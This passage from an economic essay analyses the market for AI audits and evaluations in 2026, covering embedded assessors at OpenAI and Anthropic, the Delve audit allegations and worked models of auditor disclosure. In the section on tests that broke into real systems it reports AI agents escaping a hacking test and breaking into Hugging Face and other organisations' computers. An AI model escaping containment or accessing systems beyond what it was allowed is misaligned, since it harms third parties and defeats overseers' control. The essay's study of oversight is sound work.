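This is better evidence of lost trust than the Andersen study, because insurance can't explain much of it. Investors also seem to have doubted KPMG most where its work resembled the failed audit. But the scandal broke in 2002, when Andersen was in the news and German technology shares were collapsing. Small technology companies also had other reasons to change auditors that year, such as saving money. The failed audit damaged KPMG's name, but the firm survived and kept most of its business.

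### The collapse of structured finance

Trade came much closer to stopping in structured finance, where banks pool loans such as mortgages and sell investors claims on the payments. Most investors could not examine thousands of mortgages, so they relied on credit ratings. From mid-2007 the rating agencies downgraded these securities in bulk. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), counted more than 11,000 downgrades of securities that had carried the top rating, AAA. Worldwide sales of collateralised debt obligations, which repackage other debts, fell from about $520 billion in 2006 to less than $5 billion in 2009, according to the trade association SIFMA.

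A fall of 99% looks like the market freeze in the models, because sellers knew more about the loans than buyers did and a AAA rating no longer meant that a security was safe. Some evidence suggests that ratings shopping had made the ratings less reliable. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. They call this evidence suggestive, because a security could have a single rating for other reasons.

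Two other explanations don't require buyers to know less than sellers. One is that the loans were worth less. American house prices fell by more than a quarter from their peak, as everyone could see, and banks had fewer new mortgages to repackage. The other is a shortage of funding. Many holders of these securities had bought them with very short-term loans, using the securities as collateral. Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick's *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* shows that in early 2007 a holder could borrow almost the full value of such collateral. By late 2008 a holder could borrow only slightly more than half of it on average. Holders who couldn't replace the money had to sell, and few potential buyers could borrow either.

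These explanations are hard to separate because each can cause the others. A lender who fears receiving the worst securities as collateral will lend less against all of them, so adverse selection may cause a funding shortage. Falling house prices also made it more important to know which loans were bad. Companies kept selling ordinary bonds rated by the same agencies, so investors can't have lost faith in everything the agencies did. They may have doubted ratings mainly where they couldn't check the underlying assets, or they may have wanted to avoid mortgages altogether.

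Investors also had no careful agency to turn to, because all three large agencies had given top ratings to securities that they later had to downgrade. Andersen's clients, by contrast, could move to four other large audit firms that were not involved in the scandal.

### Milk from firms that had passed inspection

In 2008 Chinese authorities found baby formula contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical that suppliers had added to watered-down milk so that its protein content appeared higher. About 300,000 infants fell ill and at least six died. Government inspectors then tested dairy products from many companies and published the results, which made it possible to compare firms whose products were contaminated with firms whose products had passed.

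*Collective Reputation in Trade*, by Jie Bai, Ludovica Gazze and Yukun Wang, uses data on individual firms' exports to measure the effects of a contamination scandal in China. Export revenue at the contaminated firms fell by 84% relative to the trend in Chinese industry as a whole. The fall was 64% as large at firms that inspectors hadn't found to be contaminated. Firms that had passed an inspection did no better than firms that hadn't been inspected.

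Of these cases, this one shows most clearly how careful firms can lose business through other firms' misconduct, as in theories of collective reputation. It is also discouraging for anyone who hopes to restore trust with new tests. Foreign buyers may have doubted the inspectors, since the contamination had happened under their supervision. But several governments also restricted imports of Chinese dairy products after the scandal. A general ban would have hurt honest producers even if they passed inspection and their customers trusted them. To that extent, the losses reflect regulators' caution as well as buyers' inferences about quality.

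### What carries over to AI audits

The Andersen case is reassuring mainly because Andersen's clients had to hire another auditor. If an AI developer or its customers lose confidence in its auditor, the developer can often go without an audit. In that respect AI audits resemble structured finance, where investors were free to stop buying and did. The trust seals show that a voluntary certificate can also last for years while giving customers very little information, as long as enough of them still respond to it.

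AI also has fewer auditors. Under AIUC-1, a client leaving Schellman could try BSI or Sensiba, but those firms might not have enough skilled staff to take everyone who wanted to switch. They could hire Schellman's auditors, as the Big Four hired Andersen's. That would keep the skills in the market, but customers would have to work out whether the old firm or its staff had been the problem.

Changing auditors wouldn't help if the fault lay in something the auditors share, such as AIUC's technical tests. If an agent caused serious harm after passing those tests, customers would have reason to doubt every certificate under the standard, much as foreign buyers avoided milk from firms that had passed inspection. An error in the audit firm's own part of the work would be more like the ComROAD case, and customers might doubt only that firm's certificates for similar agents.

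Rare failures make it hard to discover a bad certificate before a scandal. Edelman could show that the TRUSTe seal marked worse sites because he had test results for more than 900 of its members, and one in twenty failed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the same gap among AI agents, with failure rates of 5.4% for certified agents and 2.5% for uncertified ones, a researcher would need to test about 300 certified agents and many more uncertified ones. If failures were ten times rarer in both groups, the researcher would need about 3,000 certified agents. Share prices offer little help, because many AI developers aren't publicly traded.

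Part of Edelman's method would still work for AI agents. SiteAdvisor signed up to sites with a fresh email address and checked what arrived, without waiting for customer complaints or needing the sites' permission. A researcher could open ordinary customer accounts with vendors of AI agents, give certified and uncertified agents the same tasks, and record which ones leaked planted data. This would miss faults that appear only inside a customer's own systems, and some vendors' terms might forbid it.

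## The market for AI assurance in 2026

Two scandals hit the market for AI assurance, the usual term for outside evaluations, audits and certificates, in 2026. In March a whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that helps companies pass security audits, of supplying hundreds of them with near-identical, fraudulent reports. From July, AI developers disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. In a market freeze, auditors would have lost work and money, but several of the best-known ones gained both afterwards, which is evidence against a general freeze. Careful auditors can still lose market share while the market grows, and there is much less evidence about whether this happened.

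### Who does the work and who pays

Nonprofit research groups evaluate the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other developers, mostly with donors' money. Commercial firms charge fees to companies that build or use AI.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the most prominent of the nonprofits and has fewer than 50 full-time staff. According to CNBC (2026), it announced in August that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR had told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. According to its *Featured Research*, METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR concedes that these benefits give it a reason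 to keep relations with the companies "cordial".

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, campaigns for independent audits. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its funders include AIUC, which sells certification, and employees of leading AI companies.

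Vals AI, a commercial company, measures how well models perform industry-specific tasks. CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Accenture, a far larger consulting firm, has placed staff from its AI business Faculty inside Anthropic, and Anthropic pays for them. Anthropic called this a response to the urgency of the work and said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. NPR notes that Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to businesses.

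In the earlier examples, a rigorous auditor had to recover a cost of 70 from its fees or leave the market. An evaluator with enough donations can stay open without charging fees, even if no client would pay for rigour. METR's growth therefore shows that donors value its work, but not that developers or their customers would pay for it. Vals AI's funding is better evidence of commercial demand, because its investors presumably expect a profit. But it is stronger evidence of demand for performance tests than for safety audits.

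An evaluator that works for free still depends on its client, because the client controls access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". Suppose an evaluator raises 20 million a year, half of it because it has access to unreleased models. If a harsh report brings a one in five chance of losing that access for three years, publishing it costs the evaluator 6 million on average. Donors might counter this pressure by no longer funding an evaluator they think has become too lenient, but they would first have to notice the leniency.

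### Why companies bought so few audits

Demand for outside assurance was weak well before the scandals. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, studied the reasons in a report that Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, summarises. (Wahl works for Armilla, an AI insurance company that would benefit from more assurance.) He lists five:

- Many companies that use AI don't know what could go wrong.
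- Others know the risks but have never heard of independent assurance.
- Some are waiting for regulation to settle.
- Developers fear for their security and intellectual property if outsiders see their models.
- Developers already have their own testing teams.

Little in this list reflects Akerlof's mechanism. A company that has never heard of AI auditors isn't staying away for fear of hiring a lax one. The worry about intellectual property does concern a hidden quality of the auditor, but that quality is its ability to keep secrets, and even a very thorough auditor could leak. The low sales therefore look more like a sign of an immature market than a frozen one. Telling companies about the risks would probably increase sales, including those of lax auditors.

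Brundage expected large customers and insurers to force companies to get audits. The Decoder quotes him as saying that "insurance moves fast". But in May, Wahl described most insurance policies as still "silent" on AI, neither explicitly including nor excluding it, and an insurer that hasn't thought about AI has no reason to ask for an audit.

There is better evidence that buyers can't judge auditors. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* includes interviews with three people who sell assurance. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, says clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work". Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence says she has to help every client define what a good result would be, because the field lacks clear standards. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, says it is almost impossible to know what people mean by "AI audit". If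 each auditor tests something different, clients can't compare auditors by their results.

Large companies get round this by turning to one of a few well-known firms, according to Fathom. But in a field this young, some firms may be well known for reasons other than careful testing.

All three interviewees would benefit from an accreditation scheme that kept out weaker rivals, and Fathom itself campaigns for government licensing of assessors. Still, none of the three describes losing work to a cheaper and laxer firm. Their testimony is evidence that buyers can't see quality, which is one condition for adverse selection, but it doesn't show that careful firms are leaving the market.

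The market collapse that Akerlof described requires sellers to know the quality of what they sell, but auditors may not know how good their own audits are. Brown says that when a client has no system for repeatable tests, the auditor can at best attack the AI agent or test its components one at a time, and then has to judge whether the whole is "probably safe".

Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* treats trust in the assessor as a separate problem, because even a rigorous evaluation achieves little if nobody believes the assessor. The Delve affair raised the same problem in a related market.

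### The Delve allegations

Delve sells help with SOC 2 reports, which many software vendors show their customers. A whistleblower investigation alleges that the company generated fraudulent audit reports and fabricated evidence of controls, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq that draws on an article in the business magazine *Inc.* Delve disputes some of these claims. The allegations concern security, not AI safety, but customers who are shown a SOC 2 report are in the same position as buyers of a certified AI agent.

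A customer with a single report would have had little chance of detecting such a fraud. Suppose that one honest report in ten records a security incident. One clean report is then normal, but the probability that 100 honest reports from the same source are all clean is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. The Mondaq commentary similarly advises readers to be curious about "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations. Only somebody who can collect the reports can apply this test, and each customer normally sees only its own vendors' reports.

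According to the commentary, such practices are probably not the norm, but nobody can tell how widespread they are. Buyers who think this way resemble the clients in the earlier model who began to doubt all auditors after one failed, and whose doubts drove out the rigorous ones.

The commentary advises buyers to question SOC 2 reports rather than give up on them. Buyers should ask which systems the report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since, and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. If enough buyers did this, vendors with rigorous auditors would have better answers, and those auditors could gain from the affair. If buyers only collected more documents without reading them, every vendor's costs would rise and lax auditors would lose nothing.

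The lawyers also warn managers of American employee benefit plans that collecting a SOC 2 report without evaluating it may not satisfy their legal duty of prudence. A manager who accepts this advice has a personal reason to read the report. That would make this group of buyers less like the trusting investors in the ratings model, although the advice is not a court ruling.

A researcher could test whether the affair hurt honest auditors by comparing the fees and client numbers of uninvolved firms before and after March. Falling fees alone wouldn't prove crowding out, because they could reflect either less thorough audits or software that collects evidence automatically, which makes honest audits cheaper too.

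### Tests that broke into real systems

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Other disclosures followed, including one about an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

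Unlike the shocks in the models and Enron, these incidents gave clients little reason to conclude that auditors were lax, because no auditor had certified that OpenAI's agents would stay inside their test. Clients had more reason to conclude that the usual audit came too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, wants the deeper access it recommends, but its argument about timing holds regardless of that interest. In terms of the earlier examples, the incident lowered the value of a late, shallow audit and raised the value of a deep one.

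It also made clients worry that an evaluator's test could itself do harm. Some of the breaches happened in tests run by Irregular, an outside evaluator, so clients could reasonably ask whether other evaluators had the same problem. On 31 August METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. In the same post it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes that they obtained no sensitive information. Both incidents bear on the fear, raised in the Partnership on AI's report, that outsiders can't keep a developer's secrets.

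Anthropic temporarily halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities that summer because the tests could endanger other people's systems. In sales figures this would look like a small market freeze, but it was not caused by difficulty telling rigorous evaluators from lax ones.

OpenAI meanwhile wanted more outside scrutiny of its own incident. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, investigated it. They initially had two days on site and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. METR said it took no payment, according to CNBC.

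The investigation also shows that few developers could switch to better auditors at the same time. METR has since started work inside two of the largest developers, and a third that wanted the same people might have to wait or choose someone less experienced.

### From pledges to contracts

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, where they would work with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised "employee-like access" too. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document in which they agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

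Anthropic moved first, with an arrangement with Accenture that dates from mid-September. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, and holding early talks with Hugging Face. It wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. That rule doesn't cover every conflict of interest, since a firm like Accenture can own no shares and still want to protect its other business with the company.

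OpenAI took longer. In September it published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). In October it dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

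The dismissals could weaken audits whichever side is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, an auditor could learn less than before under the same contract.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of AI models.

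### What the assessors may see and publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. The details about Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which also quotes OpenAI's plans for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the arrangement at Anthropic.

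| Assessor and developer | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company equipment and internal tools; "employee-like" access | Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
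| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; code, data and intermediate versions, for agreed questions, models and periods; only employees OpenAI has approved | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests and safety documents | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI can ask to redact non-public information |

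Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive the unredacted report.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that weakens its conclusions.

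Goodfire's assignment looks more like consulting. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Critics say that OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in an NPR report that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that standards for embedded assessment don't exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the work and the choice of assessors, but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise.

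METR had proposed a broader assessment than the one it got, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Mother Jones found. A narrower scope can greatly reduce the value of an assessor's approval. The rigorous auditor in the earlier example catches 80% of unsafe systems, so about 88% of the systems it passes are safe. If the developer shows it only half of the places where a fault could be, it catches only 40%. It then passes 24 of the 40 unsafe systems along with the 60 safe ones, so only about 71% of the systems it passes are safe. A customer who recognised the auditor but hadn't read the terms of the audit would still pay 88 for a system worth 71.

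A developer can therefore get a lax audit from a rigorous auditor by restricting what the auditor sees. The theory in the earlier sections treats audit quality as something the auditor has or chooses, but in AI assurance the client partly determines it.

Lack of time has the same effect. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. The disclosure standard SecureBio follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

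Even with deep access, an assessor may be unable to show the public why it reached its conclusions. From August to October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A German version of their report, reprinted with added commentary in Uncut News' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, states that METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, which makes such a report close to a pure credence good for readers.

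Evaluators can also keep information from developers. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an AVERI pilot in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts. A developer that doesn't know the prompts can't train its model to do well on them, so a good result is more informative.

### Rising demand and unseen exits

New contracts, staff and money are evidence against a general freeze. They are weaker evidence that the incidents sent clients to better auditors, because much of the growth began earlier. METR announced its $71 million in August, so donors had probably committed most of it before the July disclosures. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR test internal models for a report it published in May, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had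 no editorial control. The autumn agreements have broadly similar terms.

Much of the new demand also comes from politics. OpenAI linked its assessments to its commitments under the White House accord, and developers know that an Illinois law will require audits from 2028. A company that hires an assessor to satisfy a president or a legislature needs one that looks credible to them. It may care little whether its customers can tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one.

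The growth is also concentrated among the few groups that work with the largest developers. METR's work with Anthropic doesn't help a hospital that buys an AI agent from a small vendor. The hospital's position is closer to that of Brown's clients, who can't tell which auditors are competent. The market for a few famous evaluators could thrive while crowding out occurs among the firms that audit ordinary products.

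Some evidence counts against crowding out among the best-known assessors. OpenAI chose METR again after METR's staff had investigated OpenAI's worst incident and published their findings. A developer that only wanted a favorable verdict could probably have found a more lenient assessor. But the agreed scope was narrower than METR wanted, so choosing a respected assessor doesn't guarantee rigorous work.

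Crowding out would also be harder to observe here than in the market for used cars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms, and that evaluators must decide what they will accept. An evaluator that turns down six weeks of restricted access stays in business and doesn't cut its fee, but it publishes no report on that company, so the public sees only the reports of evaluators that accepted the terms.

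## How auditor disclosure changes the outcome

In the earlier example, developers of safe systems chose the lax auditor because certificates didn't show who did the audit. An auditor could change this by putting its name on the certificate. It could also publish its methods and findings, which clients dropped it after a bad result, and how the systems it passed have performed since. Most of what follows is theory, and the numbers in the worked examples are invented. The evidence comes from American accounting and from experiments in which people chose or rated AI systems, and none of it measures the effect of disclosure on a market for AI audits.

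### The auditor's name

In that example, 60% of systems are safe and worth 100 to a customer, and the rest are worth nothing. Developers know which kind they have. A rigorous auditor charges 30 and passes every safe system and 20% of unsafe ones, while a lax auditor charges 2 and passes everything. When certificates didn't name the auditor, customers paid 60, and the developer of a safe system kept 58 after paying the lax auditor.

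Now suppose customers see the auditor's name and know how each auditor works. If they believe that only safe developers use the rigorous auditor, they will pay 100 for a system it has passed. An unsafe developer has a one in five chance of passing, so it would receive 20 on average from an audit that costs 30, and it doesn't buy one. Safe developers keep 70 after paying for the audit. The customers' belief is therefore correct, and a lax auditor's certificate is worth nothing because no safe developer uses one.

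Separation depends partly on the rigorous auditor's fee. If the fee were 10, all 40 unsafe developers would apply and 8 would pass, so a certified system would be worth about 88. Safe developers would be even better off, keeping 78, but customers would again buy some unsafe systems. Complete separation requires a fee of at least 20. Safe developers gain from it only if the fee is below 42, because above that they keep less than 58. At a fee of 50 they might have to pay anyway, because once customers treat a lax certificate as a sign of an unsafe system, a safe developer can't go back to the lax auditor on its own.

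The market could also stay as it was. Suppose everyone still uses the lax auditor, and customers think a developer who switches to the rigorous one is as likely to be unsafe as safe. They will then pay about 83 for a system with a rigorous certificate. A safe developer that switched would keep 53 instead of 58, so it doesn't switch. But the customers' belief is hard to defend, because if they paid 100, a safe developer would gain by switching and an unsafe one would still lose. Customers who think this through should conclude that only a safe developer would switch. Economists call this reasoning the intuitive criterion, but procurement officers with many vendors to check may not work through it.

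Naming the auditor also has a cost. With 100 developers, the 60 safe ones gain 720 in total and the 40 unsafe ones lose 2,320. Customers pay what systems are worth in both cases, so the combined gain to developers and customers falls by 1,600, which is the extra money spent on audits. The change is worthwhile only if each unsafe system would have caused more than 40 in damage to outsiders.

All this assumes that developers know whether their systems are safe. If they don't, each has a 68% chance of passing the rigorous audit and selling for 88, which comes to 60 on average, or 30 after the fee. The lax auditor's certificate also brings 60 and costs only 2, so developers would choose the lax auditor even with its name printed on the certificate.

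An incident can reverse that choice. In the earlier case, customers learned that an unsafe system costs them 150, so a lax certificate became worthless and trade stopped. A certificate that customers could recognise as rigorous would still leave a developer with 18 on average, even if the developer didn't know what the audit would find. Naming auditors could therefore restart that market.

### Who has to recognise the name

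Suppose a developer negotiates its price with each customer. Some customers recognise the rigorous auditor and pay 100 for a system it has passed, while the rest pay 60 for any certified system. If every other developer still uses the lax auditor, a safe developer gains by switching to the rigorous one only if more than 70% of its customers recognise it.

Experiments on AI seals also suggest that the issuer's name matters mainly to people who already have an opinion of the issuer. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally didn't change how much participants trusted an AI system, but that trust did rise among those who trusted the issuing institution. Participants also wanted verification of AI systems more than any other assurance, although they understood verification seals least.

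Since 2017, US audit firms have had to name the partner in charge of each listed company's audit. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li, Stein and Wright, 2019) compared companies affected by the rule with others and found little evidence that it changed audit quality or fees. But investors already knew the firm's name, and they can learn little from a partner's name until the partner has a public record. Naming the firm could therefore still be useful in a market where certificates omit it.

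After an incident, naming the auditor that failed protects its competitors unless clients doubt the whole profession. In the earlier example of such doubt, clients believe 61.5% of auditors are rigorous and will pay only 69.2 for an audit that costs a rigorous auditor 70.

Those clients need evidence that helps them tell the remaining auditors apart. Suppose 90% of rigorous auditors can document that experienced staff spent weeks attacking the system, and half of the lax ones can produce a record that looks similar. An auditor with such a record is about 74% likely to be rigorous, and clients will pay 79 for its work. Even though the record is quite easy to fake, it lifts this part of the market over the threshold, because the market was only just below it. The few rigorous auditors who can't produce a record fare worse than before, since clients would now pay them only 39.

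### Access and method

Naming a rigorous auditor can mislead customers when the client decides what the auditor may examine. In the previous section, an unsafe system's chance of passing rose from 20% to 60% when its developer showed the auditor only half of the places where a fault could be, which reduced the value of a certified system to 71. If customers can't see the audit's scope, all unsafe developers will ask for the narrow audit. They then expect to keep about 13 each after the fee of 30, so they no longer avoid audits. Safe developers keep 41, less than the 58 they kept when certificates didn't name the auditor.

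Publishing the scope of each audit lets customers tell safe developers from unsafe ones again. A safe developer asks for a full audit because it has nothing to fear from one, so customers can treat a narrow audit as a warning. An unsafe developer could avoid that warning only by accepting a full audit, which it expects to lose money on.

The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed would put some of this information on the certificate, but customers would also benefit from knowing how many days the auditor spent, what access it had, and what access it requested but didn't get. Transluce's promise to publish the requests that OpenAI refuses is useful for this reason.

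Publishing the method in full would be a mistake, because developers could train their systems on the test questions. Customers can compare audits without seeing the questions, but they need to know how the auditor chose them, whether the developer saw them beforehand, and how much time skilled people spent looking for faults outside the prepared list.

### Findings and silence

A developer that can show customers its audit report should want to do so when the results are good. Grossman and Milgrom each argued in 1981 that this incentive can force almost everyone to disclose, an argument known as unravelling. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022) summarises the conditions under which it holds.

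Suppose five developers have audit reports showing that their systems are worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. If nobody publishes, customers pay the average, 60, so the developers with systems worth 100 and 80 gain by publishing. The remaining three systems are worth 40 on average, so the developer whose system is worth 60 publishes too. That lowers the average to 30, and the developer whose system is worth 40 publishes. The last developer gains nothing by publishing, but customers can tell from its silence that its system is worth 20. No law is needed to make the other four publish, and certificates that show only a pass should lose their appeal.

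This works only if publishing is free, customers know that every developer has a report, and customers understand the reports and draw conclusions when a developer doesn't publish one. AI audits often don't meet these conditions.

Publishing costs money if lawyers have to check the report and engineers have to remove trade secrets. At a cost of 15, the three best developers in the example still publish. The one whose system is worth 40 stays silent and gets 30, because publishing would bring in only 10 more. Robert Verrecchia made this point in 1983.

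A more serious problem is that many AI systems have never had an outside audit, so a developer with a bad report can pretend to have none. Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985. If the example also included five developers without reports, whose systems are also worth 60 on average, and customers couldn't tell whether a silent developer had a report, the developers with systems worth 40 and 20 would now keep quiet. Customers would pay about 51 for a system from a silent developer, so the developer whose system is worth 20 would get more than twice its value. The five developers without reports would lose about 9 each, because customers would suspect them of hiding something.

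Customers may also be unable to understand a technical report. Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty showed in 2003 that sellers may not disclose information voluntarily if too few customers understand it. A developer in that position pays for a careful report, but many of its customers learn only that the report exists. If the law forces the developer to publish the report, the customers who understand it benefit. The others would need someone to interpret it for them, such as an insurer that charges less to cover a system with good findings.

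### Audits that customers never hear about

If customers can see whether a developer has had an audit, they can again learn something from its silence about the result. Francesco Sangiorgi and Chester Spatt studied this using a model of credit ratings in which a bond's seller chooses which ratings to publish. In the model, sellers publish any rating that investors know they have obtained. When investors can't see which agencies a seller has contacted, the seller can leave out the unfavourable ratings. Investors allow for this in the price they pay, but they still know less about the bond and make worse investments. The model therefore supports a rule that makes these contacts public.

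A register of audits would do this for AI. Each auditor would record every engagement when it began and the result when it ended, even if the client withdrew. In the earlier example of audit shopping, auditors never failed a safe system. A register would end the shopping in that case, because a single recorded failure would prove that the system was unsafe.

Real auditors also fail some safe systems by mistake. Suppose they fail 5% of them. A system that passes at the first attempt is still worth about 88. One that fails and then passes with a second auditor is worth about 31, since it is more likely to be an unsafe system that passed by luck. Three of the 60 safe developers would fail their first audit and come under that suspicion.

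The register could be even less fair to a developer that learns of a fault, repairs it and passes the next audit, because this looks like auditor shopping unless the entry shows which version each auditor tested and what changed. It might also discourage developers from seeking criticism early, when it is most useful. Exempting tests during development would remove that deterrent, but it would also let a developer try out several auditors informally and register only the one most likely to pass it.

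### Certifiers that prefer to reveal little

Unravelling is about developers who withhold a report, but the certifier may not want to produce an informative one. In the extreme case, Lizzeri's 1999 model, the most profitable certificate reveals nothing. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) gives a version that can be worked through in a few steps.

A seller knows only the probability θ that its product is good, and θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A buyer who believes that the probability is θ will pay θ². Without certification, buyers assume a probability of one half and pay a quarter. If a monopoly certifier offers a blank certificate for a quarter, every seller except the very worst buys it, because buyers assume that anyone without it is the worst. The certifier then collects everything that buyers pay, even though the certificate is truthful.

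The certifier can do better by offering the same blank certificate at many prices and letting buyers see which price the seller chose. A seller with probability θ pays θ², and buyers learn θ from the fee. The average payment rises from a quarter to a third because buyers can now adjust how much they buy to the quality they expect, but the certifier again takes all of it. Sellers keep nothing whichever price they choose, so they have no strong reason to choose the one that matches their θ.

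A real test of the product would raise the total to one half, but the certifier in this example does best by not offering one. Sellers who are confident in their products gain most from an informative test. If the certifier offers one to weaker sellers, the confident ones will want that cheaper contract too, and the certifier must leave them some profit to keep them from taking it. Celik and Strausz find that a monopoly certifier generally reveals everything sellers already know but restricts new information from tests. When information is valuable enough, sellers with good products do get a perfect test.

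This result is worrying for AI safety because developers may not know what their own systems can do, and customers need the new information most. However, the result depends on the certifier having no competitors. Only AIUC issues certificates under its own standard, but a developer can choose a different standard.

Asseyer and Weksler show that a regulator's demand for very precise tests can backfire. In their model, sellers don't know their product's quality before the test, and buyers can't see whether a seller took it. Suppose a system is equally likely to be worth 100, 50 or 0 to a buyer, and a developer that keeps it gets 60% of that value. If the test is perfect, the certifier earns most by charging 30, and two-thirds of developers buy it. Developers whose systems prove worthless hide the result, so buyers can't tell them from developers who took no test, and both groups sell for 30.

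Now suppose the regulator allows only two grades, with the top grade going to six in seven of the best systems and the lower grade to everything else. Lower-graded systems are worth 30 on average, so developers have no reason to hide that grade. The certifier charges 20, and every developer takes the test and publishes the result. Buyers can identify 29% of systems as worth 100, compared with 22% under the perfect test. They can no longer recognise systems worth 50, but Asseyer and Weksler's measure still counts this as more information overall.

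The example supports cheap audits that many developers will publish over thorough ones that few will buy. But the two-grade test is a poor model for safety, because it puts mediocre systems and the worst ones in the same grade. A hospital would rather have finer grades at the bottom of the scale.

### Past records and lenient auditors

An auditor's name is informative to customers only if they know how its earlier work turned out. A count of serious failures among the systems it passed would be the most direct evidence, but failures are rare and take years to accumulate. The share of clients that an auditor passes is available much sooner. If the first ten clients are a typical mix of safe and unsafe developers, the rigorous auditor in the example has about a 2% chance of passing all ten, compared with 100% for the lax one.

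Once disclosure leads only safe developers to choose the rigorous auditor, that auditor passes all of them, and its pass rate no longer distinguishes it from a lenient one. Customers would then have to look at what each auditor examined, or at later failures. Publishing pass rates also shows developers where they are most likely to pass, which helps them shop for a lenient auditor if only they read the figures. If customers read them too, they will pay less for the lenient auditor's certificate, so leniency won't attract safe developers.

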